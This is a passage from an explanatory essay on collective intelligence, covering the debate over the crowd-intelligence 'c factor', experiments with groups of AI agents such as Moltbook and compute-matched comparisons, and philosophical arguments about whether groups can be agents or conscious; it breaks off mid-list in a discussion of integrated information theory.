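The law professor Yochai Benkler thought Lanier was too generous to markets and too quick to lump different systems together. Google's ranking, for example, counts the links that people choose to put on their own pages. Space on a page is scarce, so each link takes up room that could have gone to something else, and Benkler compared the resulting ranking to a market price. Nobody has to give up their identity or sit through a meeting to reach a consensus, so the system is the opposite of Maoism. He also argued that networks of volunteers had caught things that newspapers missed, such as problems with American voting machines.

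Kevin Kelly, whose enthusiasm for the hive mind had provoked Lanier, conceded that a close look at Wikipedia shows an elite at its centre and far more deliberate design than outsiders expect. He considered the hive mind dumb, but argued that it produces raw material for designers to work on and goes further than anybody thought possible. It will never reach people's goals unaided, he wrote, "so we add design and top down control". He expected Wikipedia to acquire more controls over the next fifty years. The writer Steven Johnson, quoted on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, wrote that Wikipedia might resemble real Maoism after all, because a small elite was running a system advertised in the language of collectivism.

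These replies correct Lanier's picture of Wikipedia, but they do so by showing that Wikipedia meets his third condition. He had already written that well-meaning individuals guided every genuine example of collective intelligence he knew of. The remaining dispute is mostly about how many people held the belief he was attacking. Benkler doubted that anyone held it in such an extreme form, while Sanger had met people who came close.

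The reply that Wikipedia is just individuals at work deprives believers in the hive mind of their favourite example, but it leaves out how those individuals are organised. No individual could have written the encyclopedia, and without its rules the same people would have produced a pile of disconnected notes. Unlike Galton's competitors, Wikipedia's contributors divide up the labour and read, object to and rewrite each other's work.

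### Accuracy without understanding

Averaging works for anything whose errors differ. The average of ten cheap thermometers, some of which read high and some low, will be more accurate than one of them alone, but this doesn't mean the thermometers understand heat. Lorenz and colleagues likewise describe the wisdom of crowds as a statistical phenomenon rather than a social-psychological one. They also cite research showing that one person can benefit from averaging several of their own guesses, without a crowd.

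The people in Plymouth understood the question, and some knew cattle very well. But the crowd did not work out the perfect answer of 1,197 pounds. Galton calculated that mean, and only because a reader of *Nature* asked for it after his article had appeared. Nothing in the crowd had compared the guesses, noticed that they were scattered or asked why.

Dietrich and List describe how a group's estimates can contradict each other even when each member's are consistent. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, and each expert's figures multiply correctly. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which makes 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. A person who held these three beliefs could notice the contradiction and reconsider. Taking the median does not detect or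 resolve it, so somebody has to check the figures and choose which to change.

Even if we judge intelligence only by results, as Chalmers does when he measures it by behaviour, the case for calling a crowd intelligent is weaker than it seems. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a wide range of environments, and a rule for averaging numbers is even more specialised than a chess computer. The rule scores zero on Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, because it works the same way after a thousand contests as it did in the first. If next year's crowd does better, its members have learned something or an organiser has found a better way to combine their guesses.

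The science historian George Dyson replied to Lanier that all intelligence is collective, since Lanier's own thoughts came from layers of anonymous neurons, none of which understood the essay. If a mind couldn't be made of parts that don't understand its thoughts, people wouldn't have minds either. But Dyson added that not every collective is intelligent. Neurons in a brain constantly affect one another, change with experience, and together control what a person does next, while the cards from Plymouth lay in a pile until Galton added them up.

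## Do groups have a general intelligence that tests can measure?

Some psychologists think that a small group whose members talk and work together has a general ability of its own, which a set of tests can measure and which predicts how well the group will do on tasks it hasn't yet tried. This is a stronger claim than Galton's figures could support for a crowd.

### From g to the c factor

The claim uses the same reasoning as the case for general intelligence in individuals. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Factor analysis summarises such correlations by looking for a hidden quantity, or factor, that would account for as much of the variation in all the scores as possible, then a second that accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on. In sets of individual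 intelligence tests, the first factor usually explains 30 to 50 per cent of the variation and the later ones much less. Psychologists call this first factor g. Nobody observes it directly, and the evidence for it is the correlations and its success in predicting things like school grades.

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues applied the method to 699 people in 192 groups. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on five tasks and then played draughts against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. The first factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in the first study and 44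 per cent in the second, while the next factor explained 18 and 20 per cent. Woolley and colleagues called the first factor c, for collective intelligence.

If five tasks were completely unrelated, each factor would explain 20 per cent of the variation, and accidental patterns in a small sample would push the first one higher. By the researchers' own check, only a factor above about 28 per cent was worth keeping. So 43 per cent reflects a real pattern, but it is closer to what chance would produce than it sounds.

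It is also an average of very different figures. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, and the table lists this share for the first study.

| Group task | Correlation with the group's c score | Variation shared with c |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing a difficult text together | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
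| Moral judgements | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

The five shares average 43 per cent. They somewhat overstate how much c explains, because the c score is calculated from these same five results. When the researchers left out the variation specific to each task, the first factor explained 31 per cent of the total variation in the first study and 35 per cent in the second.

The paper became famous for finding that clever members did little to make a group clever. Across both studies, c had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the cleverest member, or about 2 and 4 per cent of the variation. Yet c predicted the final tasks better than either did, with a correlation of 0.52 for the draughts game. Groups with high c scores tended to have members who were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, to share the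 talking fairly evenly, and to include more women. The link with the number of women mostly reflected women's higher scores on the eyes test. Team spirit, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict c.

The researchers formed the groups at random, which may partly explain the weak link with intelligence. Individual IQs have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 15 points, but for the average IQs of random groups of three it is only 8.7. Random groups are therefore fairly alike in intelligence, so other differences between them matter more. Two companies could differ in intelligence much more than these groups did if one hired far more selectively than the other.

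### Effort, IQ and the problem of replication

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found too little support for a single factor. They objected that it explains little of the variation on many of the tasks, as the table shows for brainstorming. They also suspected that two artefacts had inflated the correlations between tasks. Some groups seemed to have made little effort. And because the same members do all of a group's tasks, their individual abilities affect every score, even if the group itself adds nothing.

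Low effort by a few groups could make scores on different tasks correlate. Suppose scores on the tasks are otherwise unrelated, but one group in ten hardly tries and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. The average correlation between tasks would then be about 0.26, almost the figure Woolley and colleagues found, even though no group had any general ability.

This could happen, but Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data don't support the explanation based on members' effort and abilities, and that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence about how strongly the factor relates to the tasks. They agreed that the measures need to improve. Some of this dispute is about what should count as intelligence. A group whose members keep one another trying has a trait that will help it with most kinds of work, but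 few people would call that trait intelligence.

Bates and Gupta disputed the other half of the claim, that c is distinct from the intelligence of the members. *Smart groups of smart people* reports three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. That is a correlation of about 0.89, compared with 0.15 in the original paper. Bates and Gupta also found no significant effect of the eyes test, turn-taking or the proportion of women.

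A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, and the choice of tasks probably explains much of it. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, noting that typing together, planning a shopping trip and making moral judgements are not typical measures of intelligence. Bates and Gupta relied more on IQ-style puzzles. Members' IQ will predict a group's results well on IQ questions, but coordination will matter more when three people have to type one document. The figures of 80 per cent and 2 per cent therefore don't apply to groups in general.

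The strongest evidence for c comes from a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of its c score, followed by the skill of individual members and then the make-up of the group. On this evidence, individual skill matters more than readers of the 2010 paper might have supposed.

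With 1,356 groups, chance is no longer a serious worry, but the studies' lack of independence is. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, observe that all 22 studies came from the team behind the c factor, that only about half had been published, and that the analysis left out published work by others, most of which disagrees with the team's conclusions. Pooling the studies does not remove a flaw they all share, such as a poor choice of tasks, just as averaging a crowd's guesses does not remove an error they share.

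Other researchers have had less success finding the factor. Two studies tested groups whose members communicated only by typing. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, the original team reported that the first factor explained 41 per cent of the variation in such groups, compared with 49 per cent in groups that met face to face. In an independent study, Barlow and Dennis found a single factor when individuals did the tasks but none when groups did, whichever combination of tasks they tried, according to LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017).

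These results could be consistent if c exists only for certain tasks. Rowe and colleagues cite a review by Graf-Drasch and others that found a single factor on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning, but several factors on open-ended tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflicting interests. If that is right, the single factor appears on tasks with one correct answer, which are only a small part of what a committee or a company does.

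An earlier review by Rowe and others asked how well c predicts performance on new tasks. The average correlation was 0.26, which means c accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. The correlation for individual IQ was only 0.06, but that figure came from just five samples, and the reviewers warned against concluding that c is the better predictor. Blanchard and colleagues cite many older studies in which the members' intelligence was central to group performance.

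Rowe and colleagues ran their own test with 85 university students in 29 groups. Two factors fitted the results better than one. They resembled the division psychologists make in individuals between fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (using knowledge already acquired). The group scores and the members' own intelligence both correlated moderately (0.40 to 0.47) with the students' marks for group assignments at university. These marks are a more realistic outcome than a game of draughts, but the study was small. The researchers chose its size to detect a correlation of 0.52, the figure from the first study in 2010. To have the same chance of detecting 0.26, the average in the earlier review, they would have needed more than 110 groups.

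The social findings are also less secure than the headlines suggested. Rowe and colleagues found no link between their factors and either turn-taking or the eyes test. Blanchard and colleagues note that most people without a relevant condition score near the top of the eyes test, and that it partly measures vocabulary, since people have to choose the right word for an emotion. They gave pairs of people tasks with a single correct answer, and their paper's title describes success as equal parts cognitive ability and confidence "plus a pinch of social sensitivity".

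### What a factor can show

In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (November 2025), Kommol and two of c's defenders, Christoph Riedl and Anita Woolley, revised the theory. They reanalyzed the same 22 studies and 1,356 groups and found that a hierarchical model with three factors, which they identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning, explained the data better than the alternatives. The model fitted especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn who knew what.

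This is a concession to the critics, since a single factor had been the main claim. But "hierarchical" means that a general factor sits above the other three, so the defenders haven't given up c. That general factor is very hard to test. Suppose collective memory correlates 0.48 with attention and 0.42 with reasoning, and attention correlates 0.56 with reasoning. A general factor that correlates 0.6 with memory, 0.8 with attention and 0.7 with reasoning will reproduce these figures exactly, because 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. But three adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so the model's fit doesn't show whether one general ability underlies all three or they are separate abilities that tend to go together.

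The same difficulty affects the original single factor. Suppose a group may or may not have each of ten unrelated habits, such as taking notes, checking sums or dividing up the work, and each task depends equally on three of them. Two tasks chosen at random will have an average of 0.9 habits in common, so the average correlation between tasks will be 0.3. With five such tasks, the first factor would explain about 44 per cent of the variation, which matches the result Woolley and colleagues obtained, even though the groups in this example have no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument against Spearman's g in 1916, and psychologists still disagree about whether g is one thing or the overlap of many.

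Whether c is a single ability or an overlap of habits hardly matters for predicting performance, but it matters a great deal for improving a group. If c scores forecast which sales team will do well next year, a manager can use them without knowing what they measure. Woolley and colleagues hoped that better tools for working together might raise a group's intelligence, and that this would be much easier than raising an individual's. If c is a single ability used in all the tasks, strengthening it should help with all of them, but if it is an overlap of habits, teaching a group to take notes will help only with tasks that need notes.

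Factor analysis also compares groups only with other groups, so it doesn't show that a group outperforms its best member, though people often take it to. A group with a high c score does better than most groups across a range of tasks, but it might still do worse than its best member would alone. Nor does the factor show that a group has a mind, just as a "general quality" factor extracted from ratings of restaurants' food, service and comfort wouldn't show that restaurants have minds.

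### Two million agents and very few replies

AI agents ought to make these questions easier to settle. Researchers can copy them, run the same group many times and control exactly what information each member gets. They can also compare a group with the same agents working alone, which the c factor studies mostly didn't do.

The largest collection of agents to study so far is Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote. It grew to more than two million agents and prompted excited talk of a machine society. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put disguised agents on the platform to post problems with known answers. They counted the society as collectively intelligent only if it did better than its best member, which is a much stricter standard than a high c score.

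The hardest problems were 2,158 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Two of the models that commonly powered Moltbook's agents got 7.0 and 15.7 per cent right working alone. On Moltbook, 98.4 per cent of the questions received no comments, and discussions reached the right answer to three (0.14 per cent). On the 35 questions that drew comments, the discussions reached the right answer 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 and 20.0 per cent for the two models alone. Li and colleagues also removed the explicit answers from these discussions and gave the rest to nine models as background reading. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

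Results were little better on easier problems. The disguised agents asked 103 school arithmetic questions, scattering the necessary facts across several comments, and 93 got no reply. But 11 of the 12 attempted answers were correct. Li and colleagues also started 50 counting games, in which an agent only had to write the next number. Thirty-five got no response, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the others followed the sequence.

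A large number of agents evidently doesn't produce collective intelligence by itself. But the test is better evidence about Moltbook than about what groups of agents can do. Woolley's volunteers had agreed to sit in a room and work on the tasks together, while Moltbook's agents had no reason to answer a stranger's exam question. Two million people with no reason to answer would do badly too. On the arithmetic problems, the agents clearly had the ability to combine facts from several sources, but they weren't in the habit of paying attention to one another.

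*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by observing the platform instead of testing it. The overall mix of topics on Moltbook settled quickly, but individual agents hardly changed in response to feedback or to the agents they talked with, and none kept its influence for long. Human groups improve partly because members learn whose advice to trust, and the agents showed little sign of this. In a simulation with 100 agents, reported in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), private estimates of real-world quantities also barely moved after a discussion. The students in Zurich, by contrast, moved towards one another as soon as they saw one another's guesses.

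Moltbook also raises the question, which doesn't come up in a laboratory, of whether the agents were responsible for what they posted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an access key could post as a registered agent. Harlan Stewart of MIRI looked into several of the most widely shared screenshots, which had prompted headlines about AI consciousness, and found that they came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. The most impressive evidence of a machine society was therefore unreliable, because people had chosen or invented it for its effect.

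Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, examined 290,251 posts from Moltbook's first twelve days and identified three agents whose timing was too precise for a person at the keyboard. These agents described their own memory files and reasoned about their limits. But a person may still have written the instructions that such an agent loads each time it starts, and three reflective agents are not evidence of an intelligent group. Human influence is less of a problem for the *Superminds Test*, which mainly found silence, so any secret help from people was too small to show.

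### Why a fair test fixes the computing budget

Teams of agents designed by developers often do better than a single agent. That alone isn't evidence of collective intelligence, because a team also makes more attempts. Suppose an agent solves a problem 30 per cent of the time. Four such agents that never communicate will produce at least one correct solution 76 per cent of the time, and eight will 94 per cent of the time. A team of eight that scores 80 per cent has beaten the single agent, but its discussions may have lowered its score.

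He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, therefore compare agents working together with the same agents working apart for the same cost. They count the tokens, or pieces of text, that a group writes, and work out how many solo agents those tokens would have paid for. The group then has to pass three tests of increasing difficulty:

1. It is right more often than one solo agent.
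2. It is right more often than a majority vote among all the solo agents it could have paid for.
3. It is right more often than *at least one* of those solo agents is.

The third test is hard because no method of choosing among the solo agents' answers could pass it. Even a perfect judge can't pick a correct answer that none of them gave. A group that passes must have found answers through what its members exchanged.

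Groups mostly failed when every agent could see the whole problem. In tests by He and colleagues on six sets of problems, none of three existing methods, including debate and a shared message board, beat the majority vote. On a set of difficult science questions, four agents using a somewhat larger model did no better than one agent alone, whether they used debate or a message board. Messages mostly repeated what their readers already knew, and confident agents who were wrong sometimes outvoted the one who was right.

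The results changed when each of four agents held facts that the others lacked. He and his colleagues used 65 decisions in which the facts known to everyone pointed to a wrong choice, and the agents could identify the right one only by pooling what they knew privately. Human groups are bad at this kind of problem because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

| What the four agents exchanged | Solo agents the same tokens would pay for | Group is right | At least one solo agent is right |
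|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 8.6 | 37% | 70% |
| Two rounds of debate | 8.8 | 69% | 70% |
| Three rounds of debate, with a hint that the facts are split | 11.1 | 84% | 73% |
| Their private facts only | 6.2 | 96% | 65% |

The agents that passed on facts did best and used the fewest resources. The agents that debated did worse because they told one another conclusions drawn from incomplete facts, and the others adopted them.

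He and colleagues also gave one agent all the facts and the same budget, and it was right 94 per cent of the time, so the group's 96 per cent was barely better. The group did much better than the solo agents in the table because the experiment kept facts from them. In practice, somebody can often give one agent everything, and then a group adds little. A group can help more when there is too much for one agent to read. In another test, the answer was scattered across more documents than any one agent could handle. A group that divided up the reading under a plan designed by the researchers was right 93 per cent of the time, while four or five agents working separately would have found the answer in about 17 per cent of cases.

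Some agents also organised themselves. Each could read only one message but could transfer that right to another agent. In about a third of cases, agents running one model transferred enough of these rights to a single agent for it to read every message. Allowing transfers raised the group's accuracy from 50 to 68 per cent. But the group used as many resources as 21 solo agents would have, about two thirds of them on negotiating and waiting, and it failed the third test. Among the five other models, agents running one formed such hubs in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and agents running the rest almost never did.

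The budget in these comparisons counts what agents write but not what they read, so it understates how much computation groups use when they exchange long messages. It also leaves out time. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem might have done no better than one agent with the same total budget, but that agent would have needed about a century. Holding the budget constant isolates the effect of interaction, but even if that effect is zero, a group may still be a reasonable choice when time is short.

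He and colleagues then asked whether a group can improve itself. Four agents solved planning puzzles together, a simulator checked their plans, and the next generation trained on the plans that worked. Over four generations the group's success rate rose from 61 to 95 per cent. On fresh puzzles the first generation gained 30 percentage points over its predecessor, the second 8 and the third 2. The gains had to shrink as scores approached 100 per cent, so we can't tell from them whether improvement was getting harder. Some of the progress may also have come from briefer thinking, because about 60 per cent of the agents' attempts hit a length limit at the start and far fewer did later. The method also depended on the simulator, and many real tasks have no such automatic check.

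A group can also be tightly coordinated without being cleverer than one agent. In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ten agents each choose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's choices and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 10, the total jumps by 100 and overshoots, so they have to behave differently. When Riedl gave each agent a distinct character and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents took on stable, complementary roles, and their joint behaviour carried information that no single agent's did. Riedl calls such a group an integrated collective rather than a mere collection, but does not claim that it beats a solo agent. A single agent choosing the total could find the target by halving the remaining range after every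 answer.

None of these experiments tests for a c factor in machines. Researchers would have to build many differently organised groups with the same underlying model and the same budget, test each on a wide range of tasks, and see whether the same groups kept doing best. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variation in the scores of 156 individual models on ten benchmarks, so groups built from better models would probably do better on most tasks however they were organised. The results so far don't suggest that one form of organisation is best at everything. Debate didn't help on science questions that every agent could see in full, but it beat a majority vote when the agents held different facts.

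## Could a crowd, a company or a network be a mind?

A group that outperforms all its members on a fair test may still not have a mind. The claim that a collective thinks as a person does tends to mix up four things: problem-solving ability, agency, phenomenal consciousness and legal personhood. An agent has beliefs and goals and acts on them. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described it in 1974 as there being something it is like to be a creature, such as a bat. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, and can own property, sign contracts and appear in court.

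None of these guarantees the next. Galton's crowd estimated the weight of an ox very accurately, but the crowd had no goals. Likewise, an AI collective could be superintelligent in Genewein and colleagues' sense, by outdoing large organisations, without being a single agent. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps a map and uses it to clean the floor, but few people think it feels anything. A rabbit probably feels pain, but most legal systems treat it as property. Legal personhood doesn't require the other three either. A company that exists only on paper can own a house, though it has no staff and has never solved a problem.

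### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made the best-known modern case for group agents, mainly in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) defines an agent as anything that has states representing how things are, states representing how it wants them to be, and the capacity to act on both. People, cats and robots qualify. A thermostat barely qualifies, but calling it an agent adds nothing because its behaviour has a simple mechanical explanation.

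The shoppers in a supermarket are not a group agent, since nothing organises them. Two people carrying a piano downstairs act together, but they are not a group agent either, because their individual intentions are enough to explain what happens. A firm, a court or a state can be one if its structure gives it aims and a settled view of the facts.

List's first argument is that economists successfully explain how firms behave by treating them as agents, and that people should provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories refer to. This argument is not very strong by itself, because economists also use models with a single "representative household" that nobody thinks exists. A better reason to take group agents seriously is what happens when a group tries to be consistent.

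*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant has to compensate an injured person. The defendant is legally liable only if their negligence caused the harm and they had a duty of care.

| Judge | Did negligence cause the harm? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
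| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three judges is consistent, but their majority views contradict one another. The court finds, by two votes to one on each question, that negligence caused the harm, that the defendant had a duty of care, and that the defendant isn't liable. Yet all three judges agree that the first two findings together make the defendant liable. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. If the court counts only the votes on liability, the defendant wins. If it counts the votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from them, the defendant loses, even though most of the judges think the defendant isn't liable.

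A group that votes on each premise and accepts the conclusion that follows can even adopt a policy that none of its members supports. Pettit imagines employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. In a group of three, each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each point passes by two votes to one, so the group approves the sacrifice.

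Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction but leave many questions undecided. Groups that never discuss their reasons face the problem too, because their decisions accumulate. A committee may settle one question in January and another in February, and find in March that the two decisions commit it to something most members reject. It can accept the implication, reverse an earlier decision or contradict itself. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't go on contradicting itself, so it has to make its own views consistent, even if that means departing from its members' views on some question.

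A court can have a procedure for finding and removing contradictions, which a crowd does not get by taking medians. But the court's independence from its members is limited, because their votes on the premises and the rule for combining them completely determine the verdict. Individual judges can also exploit the rule. If judge A knows that only the votes on the premises count, A can vote "no" on causation as a tactic to get the defendant off, and the result will look like the court's own reasoning.

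*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the idea on real courts. If a court has a mind of its own, the premises it states should carry the same weight as precedent whether a majority or only a minority of its judges supported them. The study found no gap of this kind between the court's attitudes and its members'. So the dilemma shows that a consistent group can't simply adopt its members' majority view on every question, which is a much weaker conclusion than the claim in Pettit's title.

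### Does a group mind explain anything?

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert asks what a group's mental states would explain. Suppose Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system and hires Sally. Members of the hiring committee each decide to vote for her, staff talk to one another, and somebody sends her a letter. These people's thoughts, with their documents and computers, seem to explain everything that happens, and a further intention belonging to Microsoft itself adds nothing. The sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" can still be true, just as the average American family could have 3.14 members without any family containing a fraction of a person.

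Rupert applies the same reasoning to animals. If 80 per cent of the food is at one site and 20 per cent at another, a flock will often divide itself in roughly those proportions, as though it had solved a problem. But a single great tit also divides its visits in proportion to the food it finds at each site. A hundred tits that each follow this strategy will produce the pattern without any thinking by the flock.

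An obvious objection is that the argument would rule out individual minds too, since neurons could in principle explain everything a person does. Rupert answers that people have direct evidence of their own thoughts, and that psychology captures patterns that would look like a jumble if described in terms of neurons. Group minds, by contrast, would duplicate an explanation that individual psychology already provides. Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, deny that leaving group minds out makes the explanation simpler. They argue that mentioning Microsoft's intention adds no new kind of thing to the world, only another instance of a kind that everyone accepts. That is true, but Rupert can reply that the added intention still explains nothing that individual psychology doesn't.

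The philosopher Bryce Huebner has a more promising answer, which concedes much of Rupert's complaint. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Macrocognition*, a review of Huebner's book of the same name, he excludes three sorts of group from the start:

- organisations that merely carry out the aims of a few powerful people;
- colonies, such as termites building a nest, whose impressive results come from simple rules that each member follows;
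- groups whose supposed thinking is no more sophisticated than what their members already do.

The last exclusion covers markets. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, shares in four of the companies involved fell, and Morton Thiokol's kept falling after the others had steadied. Surowiecki wrote that the market had judged Thiokol responsible. Huebner replies that traders made the judgement and the price combined their judgements. He would also reject List and Pettit's account of group minds, because it derives a group's attitudes from attitudes of the same kind in its members.

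Huebner thinks a group has a mind only if it works like a brain, with specialised parts that each handle a narrow task and pass on their results in a form other parts can use. A crime-scene team might come close, because different specialists examine fibres, blood and bullets, and their reports combine into an account of the crime. Large particle physics experiments are another candidate, since nobody involved understands the whole project. Huebner still thinks groups with anything like a human mind are rare, and that most candidates are closer to a colony of honeybees.

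These cases are the hardest for Rupert's view, because the final result may not be in anyone's head. But *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* points out that dividing up a problem doesn't by itself create another thinker. The group would need mental states whose meaning didn't come from somebody else. A graph of particle collisions, for instance, seems to mean something because physicists can read it. Rupert's objection therefore succeeds against most everyday talk of what companies want. In Huebner's cases, the two sides could agree about every person, instrument and message and still disagree about whether the arrangement should be called a mind.

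### Block's nation and Schwitzgebel's United States

"Consciousness" can mean either awareness or experience, a distinction that List takes from Chalmers. Groups can be aware of things in a straightforward sense. The FBI, for example, is aware of a fact that is in its files, affects its investigation and is available to report. List compares his university's holidays to sleep, because offices close and only an emergency gets a response. Whether a group can have experiences, such as a headache, is a separate question. In experiments by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, people were much more willing to say that groups intend things than that groups feel things, though later research by Huebner and others suggests that this intuition varies between cultures.

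In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block used the intuition against functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, describes a version in which the people of China form a giant communication network that copies how a human brain works. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, so each of today's 1.4 billion people would have to stand in for about seventy neurons. If organisation is all that matters, the network should have experiences. Block considers that absurd and concludes that organisation isn't enough.

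Schwitzgebel reasons in the opposite direction. Materialism says that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. He argues that a materialist should accept four claims:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens that acted and talked like people would be conscious, whatever their biology.
3. A conscious being can have parts that are far apart, or parts that are animals themselves.
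4. The United States has the kind of organisation that makes rabbits and aliens conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the third claim with two imaginary species. Sirian supersquids have brains spread through a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send across the sea while light signals keep the animal thinking as one mind. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no insect understands a line of the plays. He thinks anyone who met such creatures would accept them as conscious.

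For the fourth claim, Schwitzgebel starts with the quantity of information. A brain with 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, has 100 trillion connections. The United States has about 300 million people, and an eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. Other people created most of what Americans look at. If one three-hundredth of this visual stimulation counts as communication between people, that also makes 100 trillion connections. The count is generous, because a thousand people who walk past the same painted wall learn almost nothing about what the painter is thinking now. But he accepts that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious. His main evidence is the country's behavior. Its army goes around mountains instead of crashing into them, its astronomers watch for dangerous asteroids, its census counts its own population, and its diplomats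 state its position to other countries.

Critics reject different parts of this argument. Several of the objections in the table came from the philosophers in correspondence with Schwitzgebel.

| Who objects | What they reject | Schwitzgebel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those who tie consciousness to language | Rabbits are conscious | The United States uses language too |
| Block and John Searle | The right behaviour and organisation are enough, whatever the biology | They don't identify the feature of brains that matters |
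| Hilary Putnam | A being that feels pain can have parts that feel pain | Putnam assumes the opposite without arguing for it |
| Andy Clark | A nation's signals are fast and synchronised enough | The same test would exclude slow-thinking aliens |
| Fred Dretske | A nation's representations are its own, not its citizens' | Citizens are parts of the nation, not outside users |
| Chalmers, who suggests this without endorsing it | A nation's abilities come largely from the links between people | Much human thinking also happens inside separate subsystems |
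| Daniel Dennett | A nation is similar enough to a person for the word "conscious" to be helpful | The United States does more things than any person does |

Block himself has a good argument against Putnam's rule. Suppose tiny conscious creatures entered someone's brain and each took over the job of one neuron. Putnam's rule implies that the person would stop being conscious, even though they would still act normally and say they felt fine.

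Schwitzgebel's argument is weaker where it asks people to accept a mind that is both unintelligent and biologically strange. People accept that rabbits are conscious, despite their limited intelligence, because rabbits are biologically like them. They accept that strange aliens would be conscious because the aliens hold conversations. The United States is not biologically like a person, and on Schwitzgebel's account it need be no more intelligent than a small mammal. He tries to support this combination with "squidbits", alien animals with detachable limbs and the intelligence of rabbits. They make his conclusion possible, but it is reasonable to be less sure that a squidbit is conscious than that a rabbit or a talking alien is.

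Chalmers's suggestion also points to a real difference between a rabbit's brain and the United States. Nearly everything a rabbit's brain does depends on the links between its neurons, and a neuron can do almost nothing alone, whereas a single American can plan a journey, detect a lie or write a law. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system also does a great deal by itself before it passes on the results, but a visual system, unlike an American, is only part of an animal.

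Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) proposes another rule that would let materialists deny that the country is conscious. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the rule looks made up for the purpose, may not exclude real groups, and makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members' minds. He thinks his own argument may be a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to explain why it isn't, or a reason to distrust any theory that claims to cover every possible mind.

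### List's case against group experience

List thinks that group agents have little or no experience. He relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much the parts of a physical system depend on one another. Two switches that change at regular intervals can illustrate a simplified version. If each switch just reverses its own position, an observer can predict either one without looking at the other, and the integration is zero. If each copies the other, an observer who knows only one switch's position can't predict its next position, so there is one bit of dependence in each direction, or two bits in total.

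Under the theory, a larger system is divided into the two parts that depend on each other least, allowing for their size. The system's integration, written Φ (phi), is how much those two parts depend on each other. Two tightly connected networks with no link between them therefore have a combined Φ of zero, however complex each network is.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ for companies, courts and states:

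1. They usually consist of fairly self-contained units, such as departments, that depend much more on their own members than on one another.
2. Even a central body such as a board of directors would keep much of its order if some of its members began to behave randomly, because the others would adjust and the procedures would hold.
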